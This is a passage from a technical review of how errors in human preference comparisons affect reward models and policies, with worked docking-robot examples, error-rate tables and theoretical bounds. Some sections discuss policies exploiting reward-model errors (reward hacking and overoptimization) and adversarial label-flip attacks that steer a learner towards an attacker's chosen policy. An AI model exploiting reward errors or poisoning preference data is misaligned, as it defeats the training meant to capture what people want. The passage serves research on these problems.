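Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward. Rewards learned by assuming that people judge by regret also led to policies that matched people's wishes better. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. This may partly explain the low rates in Atari, where the instructions asked people to judge the outcome within the clip.

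The pen's starting angle may also help to explain the pen labels. A clip that begins with the pen near its target angle can collect reward whatever the hand does next. If the starting angle accounts for most of the difference in reward between clips, people who judge the hand's skill would contradict the reward about half the time, even without making mistakes. The published analysis does not report a test of this on the pen data.

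Yang and colleagues interpret the contradictions as noise. To test the effect of such noise, they reversed a growing share of simulated labels for a four-legged robot with four tasks. As the share approached 50%, both preference-based learners they tested did worse, and their own learner lost much of its lead. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their results on the pen tasks.

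That conclusion goes further than the test supports. A learner trained on labels of which 60% are reversed at random, with no correction for the errors, will learn roughly the opposite of the task. But their learner scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, so the pen labels didn't act like random reversals. LiRE, a learner they compared it with, scored 5 and 14, which they attribute to its need to see the same clips repeatedly.

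The labels might contain useful information that total reward misses, or the policy might have succeeded without much help from them. The pen data mostly shows people turning the pen competently, and Yang and colleagues included a behavioural cloning term for these tasks, which pulls the policy towards copying the data. They also ran their main tests on other tasks because learners can do well on this family of datasets even with wrong rewards. Training the same learner on shuffled pen labels would show whether the original labels helped. If it still scored 70 and 89, the original labels contributed nothing.

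### The same question twice, and the same question to different people

Asking a person the same question twice measures their consistency without needing a reward function. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) showed 42 people pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw ten of them a second time, mixed in with the rest. The 21 people who used a plain side-by-side viewer repeated their first answer 79% of the time. The other 21, whose viewer marked events such as collisions and charted unusual features of each run, did so 89% of the time.

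Converting these figures into error rates requires an assumption about how the slips are spread across the pairs. If every answer has the same independent chance ε of being a slip, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). People changed 21% of their answers with the plain viewer, so ε would be about 12%. If people instead guess at random on 42% of the pairs and never slip on the others, they would also change 21% of their answers, but 21% of all their answers would be slips. The rate of random error probably lies between 12% and 21% for the plain viewer, and between 6% and 11% for the improved one. Both ranges treat each answer as a choice between two clips, although the system also allowed ties. They would be too low if people remembered their first answers and repeated them.

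People's confidence was a poor indicator of their consistency. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the plain viewer and 5.3 with the improved one, a difference that could be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on crowdsourced comparisons of simulated walking and running robots. One had a single component for evaluating a trajectory, and the other had four that could specialise in different criteria. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of annotators. With 10 annotators, the two kinds of model produced policies that performed almost equally well. With 100, the average score was 84.3 with four components and 77.4 with one.

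The result suggests that the annotators differed in what they valued as well as in their random slips. If they had differed only by random slips, it shouldn't matter how many people supplied a fixed number of labels. On one task, one component seemed to favour a stable gait and another forward progress. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the policies' scores, not from a count of how often two people disagreed about the same pair.

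The table sets the measured rates side by side.

| Study | What people compared | Checked against | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari clips | Game score | 5–10% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Attempts at a backflip | Hand-written reward | Nearly 40% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pen-turning, pen-human | Task reward | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pen-turning, pen-cloned | Task reward | 55% |
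| Lyu and colleagues | Robot arm, plain viewer | Same person's earlier answer | 21% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Robot arm, improved viewer | Same person's earlier answer | 11% |

### Where the mistakes fall

The Atari experiments offer some evidence that people err more on near ties. In Q\*bert, the player's character colours tiles, and might colour one or two in a clip of under two seconds. The reward model trained on simulated answers picked up this difference, but the one trained on human answers did not. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, both models followed the true score well. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Hero, another Atari game. Plotting people's error rate against the gap in reward would be a more direct test, and would also show whether the rate falls to zero on easy pairs or levels off above zero.

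Some methods of choosing which clips to compare produce more near ties. Lee and colleagues tested several methods with a simulated judge that declares a tie whenever two clips are nearly equal. Choosing the pairs about which the learner was most uncertain produced more ties than choosing at random, but still led to better policies. A person who has to pick a winner, or who doesn't notice the near tie, might turn many of those ties into wrong answers.

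When both behaviours are bad, people seem to fall back on other criteria. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely scores, so many pairs contain no points and tie on game score. The human annotator tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This was meant as encouragement, but it trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The e-puck experts of 2013 had the same difficulty and added a "neither" answer for it. Lee and colleagues simulate a judge who skips pairs in which both behaviours are bad. This is the best case because a skipped pair adds no wrong label to the data.

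People also miss things. Before building their improved viewer, Lyu and colleagues watched 12 people each judge 36 pairs in a basic viewer, then went through the recordings with them. One person had not noticed the can hitting the table. Others said they couldn't tell how much force or power the arm was using, which the video doesn't show. These oversights can be systematic. Someone who never notices light collisions will favour fast, careless runs every time she is asked.

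Some of the 12 changed their standards as they went along. One began by marking down any run that knocked a can over, because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again. He minded less after he saw the robot pick one up. His early and late answers may contradict each other, even though each was sensible given what he had seen. The improved viewer is meant to prevent this by showing people a wide variety of runs at the start.

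Evidence about fatigue comes mainly from what people said. Three of the 12 described boredom or mental exhaustion, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". In the larger study, people spent less and less time on each pair as the session went on, but this may reflect practice as well as declining attention. Comparing the consistency of early and late answers would help separate these explanations. The improved viewer also showed a reminder to take a break after an inconsistent answer, so its 10-point advantage could come from the reminders, the marked events, the choice of pairs or all three.

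Longer clips could make mistakes more likely because they hold more details to miss, or less likely because a very short clip may end just before a crash. The Atari contractors could judge a pair in about five seconds, while people using the plain viewer needed about 12 seconds for robot runs of up to eight seconds. The tasks, people and checks all differed between these studies, so we can't tell from their error rates which effect is larger.

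Relying on memory might also cause mistakes. Most modern systems show both clips side by side, but the e-puck experts watched one run at a time and had to compare it with an earlier run from memory. The papers mention one or two mistakes in about 35 answers. That rate is low, but it includes only the mistakes the researchers noticed, and they had no side-by-side trials to compare it with.

### Where the 10% came from

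Many simulations reverse 10% of the answers at random. This figure probably comes from Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means a 5% error rate on easy pairs. They gave no measurement to support it. Ibarz and colleagues kept the assumption a year later, and their measured rates of 5% to 10% fit it reasonably well.

In 2021, Lee and colleagues made one of the simulated judges in their B-Pref benchmark reverse the correct answer 10% of the time. They explained that people make accidental errors, but again cited no measurement. This judge makes twice as many mistakes on easy pairs as Christiano and colleagues had assumed. Later researchers copied the procedure and often raised the rate. Cheng and colleagues went up to 30%. Yang and colleagues described their learner's good results at 20% as robustness under realistic supervision, although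 their own pen labels contradicted the reward more than half the time.

Other simulations use the Boltzmann model. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) sets the rationality coefficient β so that about 95% of the simulated answers match the reward. The errors occur mostly on near ties, where they do little harm.

A 10% flip rate is at the top of the range for Atari. It is within the 6% to 11% that the repeated robot-arm questions imply for the improved viewer, and slightly below the 12% to 21% for the plain one. But it is a quarter of the backflip rate and about a sixth of the pen-human rate. Random flips also reverse easy pairs as often as hard ones, which is probably harsher than most human error. But random flips average out as more answers come in, unlike a person's habit of overlooking collisions. A learner that copes well with 10% random flips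 could therefore still fail with a person who makes fewer mistakes but always the same one.

Yuan and colleagues avoid having to guess the human error rate by adding flips to real crowdsourced labels. The total then depends on how many labels were wrong to begin with. If a share e of them is wrong and the experimenter reverses a further share δ at random, the new error rate is

e + δ(1 − 2e)

because some of the flips correct existing mistakes. With 30% of the labels already wrong, a further 10% of flips raises the error rate only to 34%. Two datasets with the same added noise can therefore suffer quite different amounts of extra damage.

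### When there is no true reward to check

In most practical uses, people give comparisons because nobody has a reward to check the answers against. Repeating questions can expose slips, but not the reason for a steady preference. Suppose the docking robot's owner changes 21% of her answers when asked again, and 40% of her answers contradict a reward that an engineer has written down. Slips can account for at most 21 of those 40 percentage points, so on at least 19% of the pairs she steadily prefers the run that the engineer's reward ranks lower. She may be overlooking something each time, or the engineer may have left out something she cares about. Collecting more comparisons from her wouldn't show which, because they would look the same in both cases.

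We can partly solve this by showing her what she may have missed and asking again. If she changes her answer after seeing a slow-motion replay of the robot clipping the wall, her first answer was a mistake by her own standards. If she keeps her answer, she may not mind a few scratches. But the replay could also influence her by suggesting that scratches should matter.

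## How does a wrong comparison change the reward model and then the policy?

Suppose the docking robot's owner compares a 20-second dock with a 50-second dock and presses the wrong button. The runs are truly 3 points apart, and the reward model already scores them that way. Training adjusts the two scores after each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the adjustment, as a fraction of a full step, is one minus the probability the model assigned to that answer. The right answer had a probability of 95.3%, so it would have moved the scores by 0.047 of a step. The wrong answer moves them 0.953 of a step in the opposite direction, about 20 times as far.

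If she gets one answer in ten wrong on this pair, the updates from her right and wrong answers cancel out once the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, between the two runs' scores. The better run still scores higher, but by less than it would without her mistakes.

### A weaker signal

Let p be the probability that a judge prefers run A to run B before any flips. If a share ε of her answers then comes out reversed, she reports A either because she preferred it and no flip occurred, or because she preferred B and a flip did occur:

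P(A reported) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(A reported) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When the error rate ε is below ½, the run that the judge prefers more often still wins more than half of the reported comparisons, so the order is preserved. But the amount by which its win rate exceeds ½ is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = ½ the comparisons contain no information about which run the judge prefers, and above ½ they reverse the order.

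A learner that ignores the flips uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert these probabilities back into reward gaps. The table shows the gap it would infer for each of the earlier docking pairs if it had unlimited answers for every pair and fitted each pair separately, with β = 1 and 10% flips.

| True gap | P(better run preferred), no flips | With 10% flips | Inferred gap | Share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
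| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 0.16 | 80% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 | 61% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 | 43% |

Small reward gaps keep about 80% of their size, and large ones lose more than half. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the best policy would stay the same, because the reward would only be rescaled.

Even uniform shrinkage of the reward gaps affects the policy when training penalises it for moving away from its starting point, as is common with language models. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often, the penalty weight is 1 and the true reward gap is 3, the ideal policy would give the better answer 95.3% of the time. A policy trained on the inferred gap of 1.83 gives that answer only 86.2% of the time. A weaker penalty would correct this pair but would make the policy favour the better answer too strongly on pairs with smaller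 gaps.

### How many more comparisons?

The simplest way to overcome flips is to ask about the same pair repeatedly and take the majority answer. Suppose the judge would always be right without flips, and each flip is independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

P(majority wrong after n answers) ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2ε)² / 2)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05, so

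n ≥ 2 ln 20 / (1 − 2ε)² ≈ 6 / (1 − 2ε)²

The bound is cautious. The last column of the table gives the smallest odd number of answers that is actually enough.

| Flip rate ε | Signal left, 1 − 2ε | Data needed relative to no flips | Answers by Hoeffding's bound | Answers actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 10 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 17 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 38 | 17 |
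| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times | 150 | 67 |

Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% increases the number of answers needed by a fairly small amount, but going from 30% to 40% quadruples it. This is because the signal halves between 30% and 40%, and the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the signal's square.

Researchers rarely need to ask an owner to judge one pair 38 times, because a reward model uses every comparison that involves a run to estimate that run's score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a small example with K options and a fixed number of answers per pair. Estimating one score per option gives an error bound about √K times smaller than estimating each pair separately, so with 100 options the bound is about ten times smaller. This works only if a single score per option explains the preferences.

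For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the number of comparisons needed grows as one over the square of the permitted regret, which is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. Halving the permitted regret takes about four times as many comparisons. The number also grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the trajectories, but not with the complexity of the robot's surroundings.

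Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, added flips to this kind of analysis. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, their bound on regret is of the order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

so keeping the same guarantee under flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as for a single pair. The proof assumes a simple log-linear policy, and comparisons that cover all the relevant features. It also assumes that the learner knows ε and uses it to correct its loss function, so it does not protect a learner that ignores the flips.

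Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed learners without a correction. They asked what share of new pairs a language model would put in the wrong order after a limited amount of training on flipped labels. Their theory assumes that the model's internal representations of the training examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of wrong pairs stays close to zero until ε gets near one half. The remaining distance to one half shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If the clusters overlap more, N has to grow at least as fast as

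1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²)

where γ measures how tight they are. Near ε = ½ the share of wrong pairs rises almost in a straight line towards one half.

Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on two sets of statements with an increasing share of flipped labels. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the set whose two clusters were about 3.6 times as far apart. So a flip rate that is harmless on one task can be damaging on another. Because the clusters depend on the model's representations, the effect can also differ between two models trained on the same labels.

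### When more data does not help

Im and Li's measure counts the pairs that are in the wrong order. Even when every pair is in the right order, a policy can choose the wrong action if its actions have uncertain results.

Suppose the robot is far from its dock. It can go the long way round, which always takes 83 seconds and earns 1.7 points, or try a shortcut through a door. If the door is open, which happens 30% of the time, the robot docks in 40 seconds and earns 6 points. Otherwise it has to turn back, docks after 100 seconds and earns 0 points. The shortcut earns 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points on average, slightly more than the long way.

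The owner compares finished runs worth 0, 1.7 and 6 points. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and 10% of her answers are reversed. The learner sees every pair equally often, has unlimited answers, and fits a Bradley–Terry model that does not account for the reversals.

| Pair | True gap | Better run wins, after flips | Gap this pair alone implies | Gap in the combined fit |
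|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.7 | 1.7 | 77.6% | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 1.7 and 6 | 4.3 | 88.9% | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 89.8% | 2.18 | 2.74 |

The third pair's gap should equal the sum of the first two, but that sum is 3.33 and the third gap is only 2.18. No set of three scores can match all three percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise, at about 0, 1.02 and 2.74. Their order is correct, but the learner now values the short cut at 0.3 × 2.74 = 0.82 points and the long way at 1.02, so it sends the robot the long way every time.

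The regret here is only 0.1 points. But the short cut is the better choice whenever the door is open more than 28% of the time, and the learner avoids it until the door is open 37% of the time. Just below 37%, the learner loses about half a point per run by avoiding it.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the learner already has the exact percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result that when no set of scores can reproduce the answers, a Bradley–Terry fit approaches the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, as measured by KL divergence. The fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often, so the final scores also depend on which pairs the owner judged.

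A simulation with up to 131,072 comparisons confirmed this. As the number of comparisons grew, the error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

### What noise can reveal

Removing all the errors would not solve the short-cut problem either. An owner who never errs always prefers the 40-second run to the 83-second run, and the 83-second run to the 100-second run. Her answers fit values of 0, 1.7 and 6 for the 100-, 83- and 40-second runs, but they fit 0, 5 and 6 just as well. The short cut is better under the first set of values and much worse under the second.

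If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model without added flips, how often she makes mistakes also shows how strongly she prefers the better run. If she prefers one run 73% of the time, the gap between the two is 1 point, and if she prefers it 95% of the time, the gap is 3 points.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise narrow down the reward enough to find the best policy. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the clips, which may not be enough when actions have random results. In some environments, though, error-free comparisons of clips of different lengths also reveal the relative sizes of rewards. For example, if an owner who makes no errors prefers one 40-second dock to three 83-second docks in a row, the 40-second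 dock is worth more than three times as much as an 83-second dock. She could also compare the two routes directly, given their chances of success, instead of comparing single finished runs.

Knox and colleagues also say that structured noise helps a learner, whether people judge by total reward or by regret. They prove that in some environments no learner can recover a suitable reward from comparisons of total reward, even when those comparisons contain no errors.

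The loss from knowing only the order of answers can be large. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a language model that must choose among m strategies for answering questions but can't tell every kind of question apart. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for some goals the best possible model scores higher than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. A cautious strategy that does fairly well on every question may lose most head-to-head comparisons and still have the highest average. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no algorithm using only the order of answers can always select the best model, because the order doesn't show whether a gain on one question outweighs a loss on another.

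The learner can infer the strength of a preference from noise only if the noise depends on the gap in a way the learner knows. Uniform flips are equally common on wide and narrow gaps. In the short-cut example, the learner mistook such flips for signs of a weak preference. When an owner prefers one run 88% of the time, the gap is 2 points if she follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but 3.7 points if 10% of her answers are also flipped.

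Even noise that depends on the rewards may reveal too little. Zhao and colleagues consider a judge who prefers A to B with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

where u is the true value of each option. Values of 2 and 1 then produce the same answers as values of 0.2 and 0.1, so the learner can't tell an important question from a trivial one. In this case they prove that the factor lost can grow in proportion to m.

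Economists have met the same difficulty. *Time will tell* (2018) calls it well known, though seldom stated, that one can't learn anything about preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about how the noise is distributed, and that choices alone can't confirm the assumption. The paper proposes response times as further evidence. In practice, a learner can't count on human error to show how strong a preference is. Skalse and colleagues also warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

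### Errors that do not average out

So far the flips have not depended on what happens in the runs. Suppose instead that the owner overlooks light scrapes along the wall. One pair in ten consists of a fast run with a scrape and a slower, clean run that she would prefer if she noticed the scrape. She ranks 80% of those pairs wrongly and all the others correctly, so her overall flip rate is only 8%.

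On the scrape pairs, however, ε is 0.8 and the signal factor 1 − 2ε is −0.6. Asking her repeatedly makes the error more likely, since the majority of 15 independent answers on such a pair is wrong 99.6% of the time. The reward model learns that scrapes don't matter, or even that they are good, and applies this to runs she has never judged. A judge with 20% uniform flips makes more than twice as many mistakes as she does, but does not steer the robot towards any particular fault.

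Real noise probably lies between these cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how noise in language-model data depends on the item, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. If ε varies between pairs but stays below one half for every pair, the learner can still recover the correct order of each pair, but it needs more answers where ε is high.

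An attacker could do far more damage than random errors with the same number of flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that reverse a small, carefully selected set of comparisons to steer the learner towards a policy the attacker has chosen. Guarantees for random flips don't cover these attacks, because they rely on the errors not consistently pushing the learner in one direction.

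Systematic errors can also be harmless if they preserve the order, because an error's consistency matters less than whether it changes which behaviour ranks highest. In a test with graded answers, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that shifting the labels along the scale hardly changed a reward model's accuracy. Random labels lowered accuracy more, though gradually. On RewardBench, a test of reward models where guessing scores about 50%, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 72% with three quarters random and 53% with all of them random.

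### Why near ties cost little

A Bradley–Terry judge makes most of her mistakes on pairs that are almost equal. If a mistake makes the robot choose a 22-second run over a 20-second run, the robot loses 0.2 points. Avoiding that loss by majority vote would take about 600 answers on that pair by Hoeffding's bound, or about 940 if 10% of the answers were also flipped.

The same reasoning applies to a whole reward model. If every score is within η points of the true value, the policy that picks the highest-scoring run loses at most 2η. In the worst case, the model scores the best run η too low and the chosen run η too high, so it can't reverse a gap wider than 2η. Pukdee and colleagues use a similar argument for accuracy. A pair keeps its order as long as the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, so near ties are the first to be misordered.

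One simulation used two sets of scores for the same 16 items. Both sets put the items in the same order, but one spaced the scores evenly so that no two items were very close. When data were scarce, the learner was considerably more accurate on the evenly spaced scores, especially for the closest pairs. The difference narrowed with more data.

This might suggest showing people only clear-cut pairs. But if the docking robot's owner only ever compares excellent docks with crashes, the reward model learns to avoid crashes and little about how to rank the good docks. Pukdee and colleagues call the missing property connectivity. It is low when two reward functions could agree on all the pairs people judged and still disagree about the runs that matter. They prove that the share of correctly ordered pairs is at least

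(share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − C / (k²λ)

for whichever k gives the best result. Here λ is the connectivity, and C falls as the data grow and rises with the complexity of the reward model. The proof assumes answers that follow the Bradley–Terry formula and a reward model flexible enough to represent the true scores.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback. SHP had the smallest gaps but the highest connectivity, and the model trained on it scored 78%. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had larger gaps but much lower connectivity, and their models scored 74% and 75%. UltraFeedback had the largest gaps and fairly high connectivity, and its model scored highest at 82%, though it had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same dataset. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*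 (2026) applies the same two quantities to pairs that include the best of several generated answers. Selecting such pairs widens the gaps but can weaken connectivity.

Mistakes on near ties can still add up. If the policy makes a hundred separate choices in a run and loses 0.02 points on each, it loses 2 points in total.

### How the policy finds the errors

Training a policy on a reward model's scores favors behavior that the model overrates. Suppose a robot can produce 100 candidate runs whose true values have a standard deviation of 1 point. The reward model adds an independent error to each, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the robot picks the run with the highest score. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the highest score is about 3.5 points above average. On average, only half of that lead is real, and the other half is error.

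*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In the example with 100 runs, searching through more candidates still improves the true result, but more slowly than it raises the scores. True performance starts to fall when the errors are worst among the highest-scoring behaviours.

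Khalaf and colleagues showed this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The reward model's scores were correct except at the very top, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As the language model picked the highest-scored answer from larger samples, the true reward rose and then fell. Even when the error affected only the top 5% of answers, a rule that didn't always pick the highest-scored answer gave about 10% more true reward once the sample reached about 50 answers.

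They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a stronger model, which stood in for the human judge. Some reward models were trained on correct labels and others on labels with 25% noise. In the runs where the true reward rose and then fell, the softer rule with a well-chosen setting reached the peak without the later drop. Where a small reward model conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best to leave the language model unchanged.

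Control tasks show a related effect. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares reward models trained with and without labelling errors by measuring their distance from the true reward, ignoring differences that don't change the best policy. The model trained with errors was closer to the true reward on the behaviour people had compared, but further from it on the behaviour the policy produced during training. Testing on more comparisons of the original kind would therefore have missed the problem. Adding more noisy comparisons also seemed to make results worse. The guarantees above, which assume that the comparisons cover the behaviour the policy will eventually produce, would not predict this.

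How hard should a policy optimise a reward model that it can't fully trust? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward of language models rises and then falls as optimisation continues. They did not find a simple rule for how this depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They measure optimisation by K, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. With M comparisons, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

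√min(log M, K)

Further optimisation improves the policy until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the data can't support more improvement, and the policy risks exploiting errors. For a learner that picks the best-scored of N candidates, K is about log N − 1, so N should not be much larger than the number of relevant comparisons.

Because of the logarithm, the theoretical limit rises slowly as data is added. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%, and doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

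Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit for error-free and Bradley–Terry comparisons, but noise affects how close a learner is guaranteed to get to it. The theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and that the pairs were chosen without knowledge of those rewards. In their experiments, a large reward model labeled the pairs, and Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of its 300,000 labels. The square-root rule explained about 95% of the variation in the peak reward of their smallest model, down from 99% without noise. With noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

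## How much ranking noise can a learner with no correction stand?

Enough comparisons can in theory overcome any rate of random flips below one half. In experiments, some learners got worse at 5% noise, while another kept working at a reported 60%. The learners in these tests don't try to find or discount wrong answers. The experimenters know roughly how many answers are wrong because they added the errors themselves or checked people's answers against a known score.

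### Swapped rankings and crowd workers

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a learner that needs only recordings of poor behaviour and a ranking of them. T-REX takes short clips from the recordings, ranks each clip by the recording it came from, fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to that ranking, and trains a policy on the reward. The researchers tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. They ranked the nine worst recordings from a robot's training, which gives 36 pairs. The best of the nine covered a distance of 3.7. With a correct ranking, the T-REX policy covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 of a policy trained on the true reward.

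They then randomly swapped neighbours in the list and counted the share of the 36 pairs that were in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX's performance held up with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order and declined gradually after that.

Swapping neighbours is a mild form of noise because it mostly confuses runs of similar rank. Fifteen percent of the 36 pairs is only five or six, and the worst run can't rank above the best until at least eight pairs (22%) are wrong. Under uniform flips, a judge with a 15% error rate would put the worst run above the best 15% of the time. However, T-REX has to cope with some extra noise even when the ranking is perfect, because each clip takes its label from the whole recording and a good run can contain a bad moment.

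Brown and colleagues had crowd workers compare 12 recordings from each of eight Atari games, two at a time. They collected six answers per pair, used the most common one, and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or "not sure". That left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

| Game | Pairs in the right order | Best recording | Policy, correct rankings | Policy, crowd rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
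| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

The crowd-trained policy beat the best recording in five of the eight games, but the accuracy of the rankings did not reliably predict how much performance was lost. The Beam Rider policy lost nothing with 63% of pairs ranked correctly, while the Pong policy got clearly worse with 80%. Enduro had 34 correct pairs and 24 wrong ones, close to Beam Rider's 34 and 20, yet its policy hardly scored.

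Brown and colleagues conclude that the Enduro labels were too noisy. The way T-REX chose its clips may also have mattered. In every game except Enduro, the clip from the higher-ranked recording started no earlier in the game than the other clip. This teaches the reward model to favor progress through the game, even when the ranking is wrong. In Enduro, T-REX compared whole recordings, so the reward model had only the labels to learn from.

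Each score in the table is the best of three training runs, which hides any runs that failed. Luck may also affect the scores more than the labels do. In Q\*bert, for example, the policy that learned from correct rankings found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which none of the recordings showed.

### When accuracy falls but the return does not

Suppose the docking robot can produce only five runs, which last 20, 22, 30, 50 and 70 seconds. One reward model correctly ranks the 20-second run first but reverses the order of the other four. It gets six of the ten pairs wrong, yet a robot that picks the top-scoring run loses nothing. Another reward model ranks the runs correctly except that it puts the 70-second run first. It gets only four pairs wrong, but the robot picks the 70-second run and loses 5 points.

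The reversed order could still harm a policy that learns in small steps. If the policy starts at 22 seconds, the scores push it towards 30, 50 and 70 seconds, and it may never reach the 20-second run.

### Wrong answers during training

T-REX learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas the two learners that Lee and colleagues tested in their B-Pref benchmark ask for comparisons while the policy trains. PrefPPO is a version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, and PEBBLE adds a period of varied practice before it asks for its first comparison. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with a robot arm and sweeping an object into a hole. One simulated judge reversed 10% of the correct answers, and another followed the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1.

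Over ten runs, Lee and colleagues measured each learner's return as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning earned from the true reward. Both learners did fairly well with a perfect judge and often did poorly with either fallible judge. The Bradley–Terry judge may have been least reliable at the start, when most clips earn similarly small rewards. PEBBLE also rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes, so a bad reward model affects everything the policy is learning from until later answers correct the model.

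On the four-legged task, a judge who could call near ties equal produced better policies than a judge who always named the true winner. So did a judge who skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. Forcing a choice between two similar clips may make the reward model exaggerate a small difference, even when the choice is right.

Learning from a fixed dataset doesn't remove the problem. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tested several such learners on datasets with up to 20% wrong labels, and performance fell by 73% in the worst case. But the two learners that Yang and colleagues tested on four-legged tasks got worse only as the flip rate approached 50%.

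### Sixty percent noise, with an expert to follow

The highest reported tolerance comes from *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022), in which a policy reached near-expert behaviour even with 60% noise in the ranking. The task was to open a door with a simulated robot arm. The learner could see the states an expert passed through, but not the expert's actions, and it had a ranking of ten runs from another program's training. The reward model learned to score the expert above the learner's own latest attempts and to score the ten runs in their ranked order.

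Sikchi and colleagues describe the noise as flipping a percentage of trajectory snippets at random, which could mean either reversing answers or replacing them with coin tosses. Reversing 60% of the answers would give a signal factor 1 − 2ε of −0.2, so the rankings would slightly favor the worse snippets. Replacing 60% with coin tosses would make only 30% of the answers wrong, because half of the tosses would be right by chance, and 40% of the signal would remain.

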